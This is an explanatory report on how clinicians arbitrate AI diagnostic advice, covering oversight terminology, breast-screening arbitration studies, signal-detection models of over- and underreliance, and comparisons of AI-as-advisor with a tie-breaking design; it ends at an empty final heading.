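# Clinicians as arbiters of AI advice: who decides, what reasons they are shown and when

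## What does it mean for a clinician to arbitrate what an AI system says?

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians medical knowledge and information about a particular patient while they are deciding what to do. ONC's *Clinical Decision Support*, a page from the US government's health IT office, lists alerts, reminders, guidelines, patient summaries and diagnostic aids among its forms. Since 2016, US law has excluded some of this software from the definition of a medical device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) covers that exclusion. Many of the newer diagnostic aids are AI systems that learned from past cases. Such a system is sometimes right when a clinician is wrong, and vice versa, so a hospital that uses one needs a way to settle disagreements. Settling them is called arbitration, and a clinician usually does it.

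In a hypothetical case, a woman of 58 has a routine mammogram in Aberdeen. Two human readers see no reason to call her back, but an AI system flags the same images, marking one region as suspicious. Someone now has to decide whether she returns for more tests. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,345 such cases among 10,889 women in 2023. The AI was Mia version 3, a commercial system, and the screening service withheld its output until the ordinary reading was over. Human arbiters then looked at the flagged images again. They recalled 55 women, of whom 11 had cancer. In the other 1,290 cases they issued an override, a final decision that departs from the AI's output. Their most common reason, in 53.6 percent of those cases, was that the images showed no notable change from the woman's older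 mammograms. In another 30.2 percent, the region that the AI had marked looked benign. It will take years of follow-up to learn whether all those overrides were right.

A single radiologist might instead read the images with the AI's mark already on the screen. Clearing a woman whose cancer the AI correctly flagged is underreliance, the rejection of correct advice. Recalling a healthy woman because of a false mark, or passing over a cancer because the AI left it unmarked, is overreliance, which many authors call automation bias. The mark may also influence everything the radiologist thinks afterwards simply because it came first, an effect psychologists call anchoring.

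### Who has to act before anything happens

The AI could not decide alone to recall the woman in Aberdeen. In other systems, the AI acts and a person watches. Regulators have a set of labels for this difference, all containing the word "loop".

The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), reserves the term "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI only recommends: "Decisions cannot be exercised without affirmative actions by the human". Its example is a doctor who uses AI to identify possible diagnoses of an unfamiliar condition, then makes the final decision. Human-over-the-loop, also called human-on-the-loop, puts the person "in a monitoring or supervisory role", able to take over if the model fails or something else goes wrong. The example is a driver who changes a navigation system's route mid-journey.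 Human-out-of-the-loop means "no human oversight over the execution of decisions", as when an online shop recommends products.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* also use three labels, but a different set: in-the-loop, on-the-loop and in-command. The Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines them. Human-in-the-loop is "human intervention in every decision cycle of the system", which the Commission says "in many cases is neither possible nor desirable". Human-on-the-loop is "the capability for human intervention during the design cycle of the system", plus monitoring of its operation, whereas Singapore's supervisor adjusts a system that is already running. Human-in-command is "the capability to oversee the overall activity of the AI system", including its social and legal effects, and to decide whether and when to use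 it.

Authors use these labels inconsistently, sometimes in opposite senses. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) stays close to Singapore's usage, with on-the-loop humans as supervisors who intervene only when necessary. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, use "human-in-the-loop" for systems in which the AI decides and people feed it corrections. They use "AI-in-the-loop" for cases such as a physician who prescribes steroids, gets a warning from the AI that the patient is diabetic, and then makes up her own mind. Singapore's doctor would also fall under that label. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, classify a researcher who approves, modifies or rejects an AI's safety predictions in a clinical trial as in-command, but one who reviews an AI's choice of trial participants as in-the-loop. It is hard to see how the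 two jobs differ.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call the vocabulary of human oversight "vexingly ambiguous" and propose a causal test based on whether the system would still produce a decision if the human did nothing. If it would not, the human is a gate and is in the loop. If it would, the human is at most a switch and is on the loop. A clinician who must approve a decision before the system acts is therefore in the loop, while one who has a minute to veto it is on the loop, even though the two systems look almost alike on screen. A compulsory sign-off counts as a gate however routine it has become. One person can also hold both positions at once, like the occupant of a car that asks before changing lanes but picks its own route.

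This test works on any hospital system, whatever the vendor calls it, and it defines the terms used from here on. Human-in-the-loop means nothing happens until a human has decided on the case. Human-over-the-loop means the AI works while a human supervises and can take over. Human-on-the-loop means the same thing, so this report does not use it. Human-in-command refers to authority over the system as a whole, such as a hospital's choice of which patients the system covers. A deferral occurs when a rule makes the AI hand a case to a human because the AI should not settle it.

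None of these positions guarantees good supervision. Baum and Laux say that a person in the right causal place still needs the information, the ability and the authority to use it. TechDispatch's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor, describes many assumptions as flawed, including that automation leaves human judgment unaffected and that operators have the authority to decide. A radiologist who must clear two hundred images before lunch is in the loop by any definition, but may still be approving whatever the system suggests.

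### Where arbitration comes from

Breast screening used arbitration before it used AI. In the UK, two people read every mammogram. When they disagree, some services have a third reader make the definitive decision and others convene a small panel, according to Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016), since withdrawn. Local rules also differ on which cases go to arbitration. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied two London centers. One arbitrated only disagreements, and the other also arbitrated every case that both readers wanted to recall.

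The 2016 guidance treats arbitration as a separate skill from reading. It recommends that arbitrators have more than two years' experience in breast screening, read more than 5,000 films a year and work regularly in the clinics where recalled women have their tests, because there they learn which recalls were worth making. The guidance rests on expert opinion, but its claim that "the arbitrator cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading" follows almost by logic. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that get flagged, and specificity is the share of healthy cases correctly left unflagged. A case normally reaches the arbitrator only if a reader has flagged it, so the arbitrator can improve specificity by dismissing false alarms, and will sometimes dismiss a true one, but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed. An AI used as an extra reader changes this by adding cases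 for the arbitrator to review, which is how the 11 additional cancers in Aberdeen were found.

With AI involved, the word covers three different jobs.

One kind of dispute is between a clinician and the AI. In the design that *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls AI-as-advisor and describes as dominant, the AI makes a recommendation and one human accepts or rejects it. The clinician is then both a party to the dispute and its judge, and may have seen the AI's answer before forming any view of the case.

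In another arrangement, a clinician arbitrates between a colleague and the AI. In *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a human and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands. If they differ, a second human, who has no earlier answer of their own to defend, breaks the tie. Warren and colleagues tested a similar arrangement in which the AI replaced the second mammogram reader and pairs of human readers arbitrated. The weakness is that if the first human and the AI make the same mistake, nobody else reviews the case. The correlation between human and AI errors therefore matters a great deal, and *The hybrid confirmation tree* makes it central to the analysis.

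The clinician's remaining job is to choose between competing AI outputs. *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025) proposes showing radiologists both outputs when two models disagree, so they can go straight to the contested finding. In systems where several AI agents discuss a case, one agent may simply repeat another. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) advises clinicians not to treat repeated agreement as a second opinion unless the later agent has gone back to the source material and added something. Systems should present contradictory claims about the same finding to clinicians as open questions. There is some evidence that clinicians like this. In *CHORAL* (2026), a system in which several agents interpret patient-generated health data, the largest difference between the two test conditions was in clinicians' ratings of how well they were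 supported in recognizing alternative interpretations. However, the study did not establish that clinicians relied on correct outputs and rejected wrong ones.

### What the clinician sees of the AI's reasons

In all three jobs the clinician may get more than a bare answer. An explanation is any information offered about why an AI gave its output, and *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) separates explanations of a single output from those that describe a model's general behavior across many patients. Arbitration mostly needs the former. The main kinds are easy to picture on the Aberdeen mammogram:

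- A confidence score is the probability that the AI attaches to its output, say 87 percent for cancer. (It stretches the definition, since it gives the strength of the output and no reason for it.)
- A heat map colors the parts of the image that contributed most to the output; Grad-CAM is a common method for drawing one.
- Feature attribution assigns each input, such as the woman's age or a laboratory value, a share in the result, often with the methods SHAP or LIME.
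- Similar cases are past patients with comparable findings, shown together with what they turned out to have.
- A counterfactual describes a change in the input that would have changed the output, for instance that the AI would not have flagged the image without one cluster of calcium specks.
- A written rationale sets out reasons in sentences, and a language model can write a fluent one for a wrong answer as well as for a right one.

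Developers do not always guess correctly which explanations clinicians want. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed a team whose system estimated infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The team had expected to need SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM, but the clinicians were content with a graph of the system's predictions over five-second windows, which let them see where the risk estimate came from. For one child the system predicted a 76 percent risk, but the clinicians looked at the graph and concluded that the risk was low. The team took this as a sign that the format worked, because the clinicians had considered the prediction even while rejecting it. That is a reasonable reading of one project, but it concerns trust and use, and leaves open whether the graph made anyone more accurate. TechDispatch lists "Transparency and explainable AI improve human oversight" as a flawed assumption.

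Progressive disclosure controls the timing of explanations by showing the essential information first and further detail on request or when a set condition is met. The idea comes from software interfaces. A print dialog, for example, shows the printer and the number of copies but keeps the color profiles behind a button for more options, which gives beginners less to read but adds a click for experts. *Designing Explainable AI for Healthcare Reviews* (2026) applies this to AI explanations by first showing a short plain-language summary, which users can expand to see which passages of a review drove the classification. This is expected to reduce mental load, but the layered version was still planned and had not yet been evaluated. Aberdeen used a basic form of conditional disclosure, in which readers saw the AI's opinion only after they had finished their own reading, and only if it called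 for a recall that they had not made.

### Counting the errors

To illustrate the accuracy terms, suppose one radiologist, with the AI's advice on screen, reads the mammograms of 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer.

| Women | AI output | Number | Radiologist recalls | Radiologist clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With cancer | Flagged (right) | 80 | 70 | 10 (underreliance) |
| With cancer | Not flagged (wrong) | 20 | 5 | 15 (overreliance) |
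| Without cancer | Flagged (wrong) | 990 | 296 (overreliance) | 694 |
| Without cancer | Not flagged (right) | 8,910 | 100 (underreliance) | 8,810 |

The AI alone flagged 80 of the 100 women with cancer (80 percent sensitivity) and cleared 8,910 of the 9,900 without it (90 percent specificity). After the radiologist's decisions, sensitivity was 75 percent and specificity 96 percent. The radiologist followed 311 of the AI's 1,010 wrong outputs and rejected 110 of its 8,990 right ones. Of the 809 overrides, 699 were correct. Overall accuracy rose from 89.9 to 95.8 percent, but five fewer women had their cancer found. A hospital that tracked only accuracy, or only the share of overrides that were correct, would rate this radiologist well and miss the drop in cancers found.

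The counts also don't show how the AI's advice affected the radiologist. The 15 cancers that both missed count as overreliance, but the radiologist might have missed them without the AI. Distinguishing overreliance from an independent miss requires a record of what the radiologist thought before seeing the AI's output.

Sensitivity also depends on which patients count as diseased. Warren and colleagues counted every cancer that surfaced within 39 months of screening, including those no reader could have been expected to see at the time, and found sensitivities just under 50 percent for both human readers and the AI-assisted arm. For the cancers that screening had originally detected, sensitivity was about 92 percent in both.

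## Is it better to advise one clinician or to have a second clinician break ties?

On current evidence, having a second clinician break ties leads to more accurate decisions than giving a single clinician AI advice, but it takes more clinician time and protects less against AI errors. Most of the evidence comes from *Beyond AI advice*, which compared the two approaches, called the hybrid confirmation tree and AI-as-advisor, on the same cases.

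Advice can change a decision only when the clinician and the AI would have answered differently. Suppose a dermatologist thinks a mole is harmless, the AI calls it melanoma, and nobody else will look at it. She should switch if the AI is right and keep her answer if it is wrong. When they disagree, the AI can be right less often than its overall record suggests. If she is right about 80 percent of moles and the AI about 90 percent, and their errors are unrelated, the AI is right in only 69 percent of their disagreements. The outcome then depends on how well she can tell good advice from bad for each mole.

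### Telling right advice from wrong

*Beyond AI advice* models this with signal detection theory, a standard way of describing how well people pick out a signal (here, correct advice) from noise. The hit rate (HR) is how often people switch to the AI's answer when it is right and their own is wrong. The false alarm rate (FAR) is how often they switch when the AI is wrong and their own answer is right. A low hit rate means underreliance, and a high false alarm rate means overreliance.

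Two measures can be calculated from these rates. Discrimination is d′ = z(HR) − z(FAR), where z converts a rate into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. d′ is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. Response bias is c = −½[z(HR) + z(FAR)], which is positive for people who tend to reject advice and negative for people who tend to accept it. A clinician can shift her bias by deciding to trust the AI more, which raises both rates, but she has to notice something in the case or the output that separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones to improve her discrimination.

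Let pH be the probability that the clinician is right without help, and pAI the probability that the AI is right. If the clinician never abandons an answer that the AI shares, then:

advisor accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)(1 − FAR) + (1 − pH)·pAI·HR

The first term covers cases that the clinician and the AI both get right. The second covers cases where the clinician is right, the AI is wrong and she rejects its advice. The third covers cases where she is wrong, the AI is right and she takes its advice. Cases that both get wrong add nothing to the total.

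Averaged over the ten datasets in *Beyond AI advice*, people took correct advice that contradicted them only 34 percent of the time and rejected incorrect advice 80 percent of the time. So HR is 0.34 and FAR is 0.20, which makes d′ about 0.43 and c about 0.63. This means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and leaned strongly towards keeping their own answer. For a clinician with pH = 0.80 and an AI with pAI = 0.90, the formula gives 0.720 + 0.064 + 0.061 = 0.845, which is better than the clinician's 0.80 without advice but worse than the AI's 0.90 alone.

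Telling clinicians to trust the AI more would raise accuracy in this example, but it would leave them with almost nothing to do. At a d′ of 0.43, a clinician with the best possible bias accepts about 98 percent of right advice and 95 percent of wrong advice. Accuracy is then 90.1 percent, only 0.1 percentage points above the AI alone.

Many of the people in those averages were laypeople, but radiologists can be just as reluctant. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (2026) covers a keynote in which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomized study of 227 radiologists. An AI model for chest X-rays outperformed 78 percent of them on a common accuracy measure. Seeing its output did not improve their performance on average, because they gave it too little weight.

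### How the tree works

The hybrid confirmation tree removes the need to judge advice. The first clinician and the AI answer separately, and a second clinician judges the case only if their answers differ.

If all errors are independent and both clinicians are equally good:

tree accuracy = pH·pAI + pH(1 − pAI)·pH + (1 − pH)·pAI·pH

Only the last factor in the second and third terms differs from the advisor formula. The tie-breaker needs only to be good at diagnosis, whereas the advised clinician had to be good at spotting bad advice.

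If the clinicians are again right 80 percent of the time and the AI 90 percent, the tree scores 0.720 + 0.064 + 0.144 = 0.928. The second term happens to be the same in both designs, because a tie-breaker with 80 percent accuracy rejects wrong AI answers as often as a clinician with a 20 percent false alarm rate. All of the gain comes from the 18 percent of cases in which the AI is right and the first clinician is wrong. The advised clinician switches to the AI's answer in about a third of these cases, while the tie-breaker gets four-fifths of them right.

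The tie-breaker reviews 26 percent of cases, so the tree uses 1.26 clinician judgments per case, against 1 for the advisor design. Whether this adds to a hospital's workload depends on what the hospital does now. A human-only majority vote, with two clinicians and a third if they differ, would use 2.32 judgments per case and reach only 89.6 percent accuracy. *The hybrid confirmation tree* compared the tree with this kind of vote on six datasets, two of them on skin cancer. The tree used 28 to 44 percent fewer human judgments and was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate, with the largest gain on magnified images of skin lesions.

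A hospital can also adjust the tree by changing the score at which the AI flags a case. A flag from either clinician would be enough to call a case positive if the AI flagged everything, while both clinicians would have to flag it if the AI flagged nothing. Between these extremes, a lower threshold means less missed disease but more false alarms, so a screening service worried about missed cancers could lower it without retraining its readers.

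### The comparison on ten datasets

*Beyond AI advice* tested the tree in a simulation, not in a clinic. The researchers used ten existing datasets in which people had made decisions with and without AI advice (41,809 decisions by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases). For each case, they took every possible pair of people who had decided without advice, placed the AI's answer between them and applied the rules. They then compared the results with the decisions of people who had received the advice.

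The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95 percent interval 3.73 to 5.27). Ties arose in 20 to 49 percent of cases. In the four medical datasets, however, the gains are less certain than the headline number, and three of the four are smaller:

| Task and year of study | Clinicians | AI and its accuracy | Gain from the tree (95% interval) | Ties |
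|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma or harmless mole, 2024 | 109 | ResNet50, 80% | 3.3 points (1.0 to 5.7) | 33% |
| Skin lesion, malignant or benign, 2022 | 20 | ResNet-18, 83% | 4.7 points (−3.3 to 12.1) | 35% |
| Colonoscopy lesions, experts, 2022 | 10 | Diagnostic aid, 79% | 2.2 points (0.9 to 3.5) | 20% |
| Colonoscopy lesions, non-experts, 2022 | 11 | Diagnostic aid, 79% | 1.1 points (−0.1 to 2.5) | 25% |

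Two of the four intervals include zero. More than 60 percent of the cases came from one dataset on whether offenders would be rearrested, where the gain was 5.8 points, which probably raised the pooled figure. The AI systems were also weak by today's standards. The only chatbot among them, ChatGPT 3.5, was right about just 52 percent of news headlines.

In four of the datasets, some conditions also gave people explanations. These 16 conditions add 50,390 decisions. *Beyond AI advice* counts the tree as better in 11 of them, about equal in two and worse in three. The three worse results all came from a task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where unaided people were right 51 percent of the time, so the tie-breaker did little better than chance. The 11 better results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because only four have intervals that exclude zero. One of those four is from the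 melanoma dataset, and in the other three people saw highlighted words or example reviews but never the AI's verdict, so they received hardly any advice.

Whether a tie-breaker helps depends on how accurate that person is. In five datasets, the same people worked with and without advice, so the researchers could sort them by unaided accuracy. Compared with giving the first person AI advice, a tie-breaker from the top third added 5.6 to 17 points, depending on how good the first person was, while one from the bottom third subtracted 1 to 3.3 points. A hospital that adopts the tree should therefore have junior colleagues do the first reading and its best diagnosticians settle the disagreements, which also limits the demand on senior staff.

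The simulated tie-breakers were ordinary participants who had judged the case alone, not knowing their answers would break a tie. A hospital arbiter knows that a colleague and an AI have disagreed, may see both answers and can often look up older images. I expect that information to help on balance, but it could also reintroduce anchoring, and the simulation can't show which effect is larger.

### When two clinicians make the same mistake

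The tree's formula assumes that a tie-breaker is equally likely to be right whichever of the other two is wrong. In the ten datasets, however, tie-breakers sided with a correct AI 71 percent of the time but rejected an incorrect one only 47 percent of the time. With those rates, the tree's accuracy in the worked example falls to 0.720 + 0.038 + 0.128, or about 0.885. This is still four percentage points better than the advised clinician, but now worse than the AI alone.

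The tree overrules the AI only when both clinicians disagree with it. If errors were independent, the clinicians would rightly overrule it in 6.4 percent of all cases and wrongly in 3.6 percent, a net gain of 2.8 points. At the observed rates, they rightly overrule it in 3.8 percent and wrongly in 5.2 percent, a net loss of about 1.5 points. Errors can coincide because a melanoma that looks like an ordinary mole to one dermatologist will often look like one to the next, and a harmless mole odd enough to mislead the AI may also mislead the tie-breaker.

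The same arithmetic indicates what happens as AI improves while clinicians stay at 80 percent:

| AI alone | Advised clinician | Tree, independent errors | Tree, observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 80.0% | 86.4% | 77.2% |
| 80% | 82.2% | 89.6% | 82.9% |
| 90% | 84.5% | 92.8% | 88.5% |
| 97% | 86.1% | 95.0% | 92.5% |

These are illustrations, since a different AI would change how often people accept advice or break ties correctly. At the observed rates, the tree does worse than the AI alone once the AI is right more than about 87 percent of the time. With fully independent errors, the threshold rises to about 94 percent. Real data fit this pattern, as the AI alone did better than the tree in all six datasets of *The hybrid confirmation tree*, even on rearrest predictions, where the AI was only slightly better than people.

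So once an AI is well ahead of the clinicians, both designs lower average accuracy, but the tree lowers it less. Keeping clinicians then has to be justified on other grounds, such as legal accountability or protection against unexpected failures. The advisor design offers more of that protection, because when the AI was wrong, advised people were right about 12 percentage points more often than the tree. If a new scanner cut an AI's accuracy from 90 to 70 percent without anyone noticing, the tree would do worse than a clinician with or without AI advice (top row of the table).

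Some tasks may produce fewer shared errors than others. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) pooled independent diagnoses from physicians and language models on more than 2,000 written cases. The mixed groups were more accurate than individual physicians, single models, and groups of only physicians or only models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to physicians and models making systematically different errors, which cancel out. The task was also open-ended. When there are hundreds of possible diagnoses, two parties who are both wrong are less likely to give the same wrong answer than when the only options are malignant and benign.

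### Do humans and AI together beat the better of the two?

Researchers had noticed that the advisor design fell short before anyone tested the tree against it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. Humans with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.23). In more than 95 percent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the results mostly concern AI as an advisor and provide little evidence about tie-breaking.

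On average, combining humans with AI beat either alone when the humans were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows both patterns with the same interface and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each task. With the AI's help, people's accuracy rose from 81 to 90 percent on bird photographs and from 55 to 69 percent on fake hotel reviews, which was still below the AI's 73 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI on it. In signal detection terms, they have higher discrimination.

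Newer AI has not changed the overall result. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies, and covered 420 papers by late October 2026. Humans with AI again did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the human or the AI (g = −0.35), though only 54 of the experiments had measured the AI alone. Results were better where humans and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is an association across studies and may have other causes.

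Medical reviews agree. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a language model did not consistently outperform the model alone. An earlier meta-analysis of 52 health care studies, summarized in *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that the two together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

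### Can clinicians learn which advice to reject?

The advisor design would look much better if clinicians could improve their discrimination with practice, but most experiments gave participants little chance to improve. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session, about 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

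When people received explanations without feedback, the combination of human and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, it tended to do better (g = 0.30), although the interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

In two experiments reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), feedback did not keep physicians from being misled by AI labels. The 223 participants, recruited online, each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. A supposed AI had labeled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug, then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

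In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, the drug worked equally well in both groups: 70 percent of patients recovered with it and 20 percent without. Physicians gave it to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both. In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70 percent of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37 percent of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct answer was zero for both.

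Because the physicians had followed the label, they lacked the evidence they needed to question it. In the first experiment they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients fared without the drug. A physician who simply reported the share of treated patients who recovered would have said 70, close to the ratings for that group in both experiments.

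This result calls for caution because participants reported their own profession, knew nothing about the patients except the label, and had no reason to think the AI was untested. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* also notes that members of the public had behaved the same way in an earlier version of the task. That version did not present the labels as AI-based, so the effect may have more to do with labels than with AI.

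The physicians' deference to the AI seems at odds with *Beyond AI advice*, where people usually kept their own answer. The difference may be that those people already had an answer, whereas the physicians had no opinion about an invented disease and adopted the AI's label. In both settings people stayed with the first answer they had, which doesn't help them tell good advice from bad. Practice on the wards is unlikely to correct this by itself, because feedback there is slower and patchier than in the experiments, as with the overrides in Aberdeen.

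## What happened when radiologists arbitrated between a colleague and an AI?

Readers who arbitrated between a colleague and an AI rejected most of the AI's false alarms, but also most of the cancers it had flagged before anyone else found them. Their final decisions were about as accurate as those reached with two human readers, and took roughly a third less reading time. The main evidence is a March 2026 study by Warren and colleagues. Its arbiters knew they were settling a case and saw both opinions, unlike the simulated tie-breakers in the hybrid confirmation tree.

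### Two rules for the same kind of case

The British program invites women aged 50 to 70 for a mammogram every three years. The two readers may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers. The second reader can often see what the first decided, as at four of the five services in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), a companion to the Warren study that used the same AI.

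One of the two London centers in the Warren study arbitrated every recall. The other arbitrated only disagreements, so a woman whom both readers wanted to recall went straight to the assessment clinic.

The local arbitration rule seems to affect how people read. At the center that arbitrated only disagreements, one or both human readers flagged 6.4 percent of healthy women. At the center that arbitrated every potential recall, they flagged 11.2 percent, probably because a flag there doesn't automatically lead to a recall. After arbitration, the figures were 3.6 and 3.4 percent.

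### How the study worked

The AI was version 1.2 of Google's mammography system, and Google staff took part in the research. The researchers drew 25,000 women from each center, most of them screened in 2016. They excluded women whose mammograms the AI could not process, for instance because of breast implants or extra images. This left 45,602 women.

Every woman appeared in both arms of the study. The human arm used the decisions that two readers had made at the time. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader's with the AI's. Wherever the local rule called for arbitration, a pair of present-day readers made a new decision together. They arbitrated 3,449 cases in the human arm and 5,283 in the AI arm. Arbitrating the human arm again was a good precaution, since people may read differently in a study than in a clinic.

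The 22 readers had an average of 13.5 years' experience, but only one had used AI before. They watched a ten-minute video and worked through 100 training cases that showed the AI's decision and the true outcome. For each study case, a pair of readers looked at the current mammogram, then any from the previous round. They then saw the first reader's notes and, in the AI arm, the AI's output, which consisted of boxes around suspicious areas without a score or reason.

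After arbitration, sensitivity was 48.0 percent in the human arm and 49.2 percent in the AI arm, a difference of 1.2 points (95 percent interval −0.7 to 3.2). Specificity was 96.5 and 96.8 percent, a difference of 0.3 points (0.0 to 0.6). The study mainly tested whether the AI arm was non-inferior, meaning no worse than the human arm by more than a margin fixed in advance. The AI arm was non-inferior on both measures.

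The margin of five percentage points was generous. A five-point drop in specificity would have meant recalling about 2,200 more healthy women, on top of about 1,600 in the human arm. Warren and colleagues accept that they could have set a tighter margin for specificity. A tighter margin would have made little difference here, because both intervals would also have met a margin of one point.

### Why sensitivity was only about 50 percent

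Over the 39 months of follow-up, doctors diagnosed cancer in 723 women. The initial screening had found 352 of the cancers. Another 136 were interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds, and 235 were found at the next round three years later.

A pathway that caught exactly the cancers the original screening caught would therefore score 352 out of 723, or 48.7 percent. To do much better, it would have to find cancers earlier than the original readers did. The long follow-up makes it possible to see whether the AI did, which a study that counted only the cancers found at screening could not show.

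The table gives the share of each group flagged by at least one of the two readers, then the share recalled after arbitration.

| Women | Human arm: flagged | Human arm: recalled | AI arm: flagged | AI arm: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancer (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Cancer found at the next round (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
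| All cancers (723) | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| No cancer (44,879) | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

The 100 percent in the first row is true by definition, because that group includes only cancers that a human reader had flagged. This slightly favors the human arm.

### What arbitration gained and lost

In the AI arm, arbitration raised specificity from 88.2 to 96.8 percent, which spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall. It also removed nearly all of the AI's advantage in finding cancer. When the percentages are converted to counts, the first reader and the AI together flagged 473 cancers before arbitration, 70 more than two human readers did. After arbitration, the totals were 356 with the AI and 347 without it, a lead of nine.

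Nearly all of the lost lead was in interval and next-round cancers. The arbiters overruled the AI on 80 of the about 105 it had flagged (76 percent), and on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women whose false alarms reached arbitration (74 percent). They were therefore no more likely to uphold an AI flag when the woman had one of these cancers than when she was healthy, which in signal detection theory means their discrimination on these cases was about zero. They did far better on the cancers that screening had originally found, overruling the AI on 13 of the more than 300 it flagged.

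This doesn't mean the radiologists were careless. Of the 8,732 cases they arbitrated, 8,148 involved healthy women, and when they overruled the AI's advice to recall a woman, they were right 96 percent of the time. A radiologist with that record would have little reason to suspect she was missing cancers.

The same loss explains why the two companion studies give such different impressions. Kelly and colleagues estimated that replacing the second reader with the AI would raise cancer detection by 17.7 percent. But they could only model which cancers would reach arbitration or the clinic, not which ones arbiters would then dismiss. The Warren study found almost the same gain at the equivalent stage, 17.4 percent before arbitration, but after people had arbitrated the gain was 2.6 percent, too small to distinguish from chance.

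An earlier simulation had the opposite problem. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) combined Mia version 2.0 with past human decisions on 275,900 mammograms. If the AI disagreed with the first reader, the simulation reused the original arbitration decision. If there had been no arbitration, it used the second reader's decision, which in those cases matched the first reader's. The simulation therefore always overruled the AI when it flagged a woman both humans had cleared, so it could not show the AI finding an extra cancer in that group.

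### The 93 cancers that readers overruled

The AI correctly recalled 93 women with cancer whom the arbiters then cleared. Screening had originally found 13 of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 appeared at the next round. Experts who took no part in the arbitration had marked the cancer's position for 84 of the women, so the researchers could check whether the AI's boxes were in the right place:

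| What the AI had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer, and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer, plus other areas | 20 |
| One cancer but not another, in women with more than one | 4 |
| Only areas without cancer | 36 |

In the last group, the AI flagged the right woman but marked the wrong place. An arbiter who saw normal tissue in the box had good reason to dismiss the flag. The companion study found the same weakness in the AI's standalone results. When the AI flagged a future interval cancer, it marked the correct breast 88 percent of the time but the precise spot only 58 percent.

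False boxes probably hurt too. The 93 cases averaged 1.27 false boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer and 0.12 for healthy women. Arbiters said they were dissatisfied with the AI's assessment in 87 percent of these cases, compared with 48 percent of all cases they arbitrated in the AI arm.

Readers said that mammograms from the previous round also changed their decision in roughly two-thirds of the cases that had them (the paper gives both 65.7 and 71 percent). About three-quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of all the women in AI-arm arbitration. The AI looked only at the current images. An area that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, and lack of change was also the most common reason for overriding the AI in Aberdeen. But the comparison misleads readers when a cancer grows slowly.

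In the survey afterwards, 15 of the 21 readers who replied said they "somewhat trusted" the AI, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve called it unreliable on calcifications, small calcium deposits that are mostly benign but can be an early sign of cancer, and twelve called it unreliable on women with older images.

### Could better explanations have saved them?

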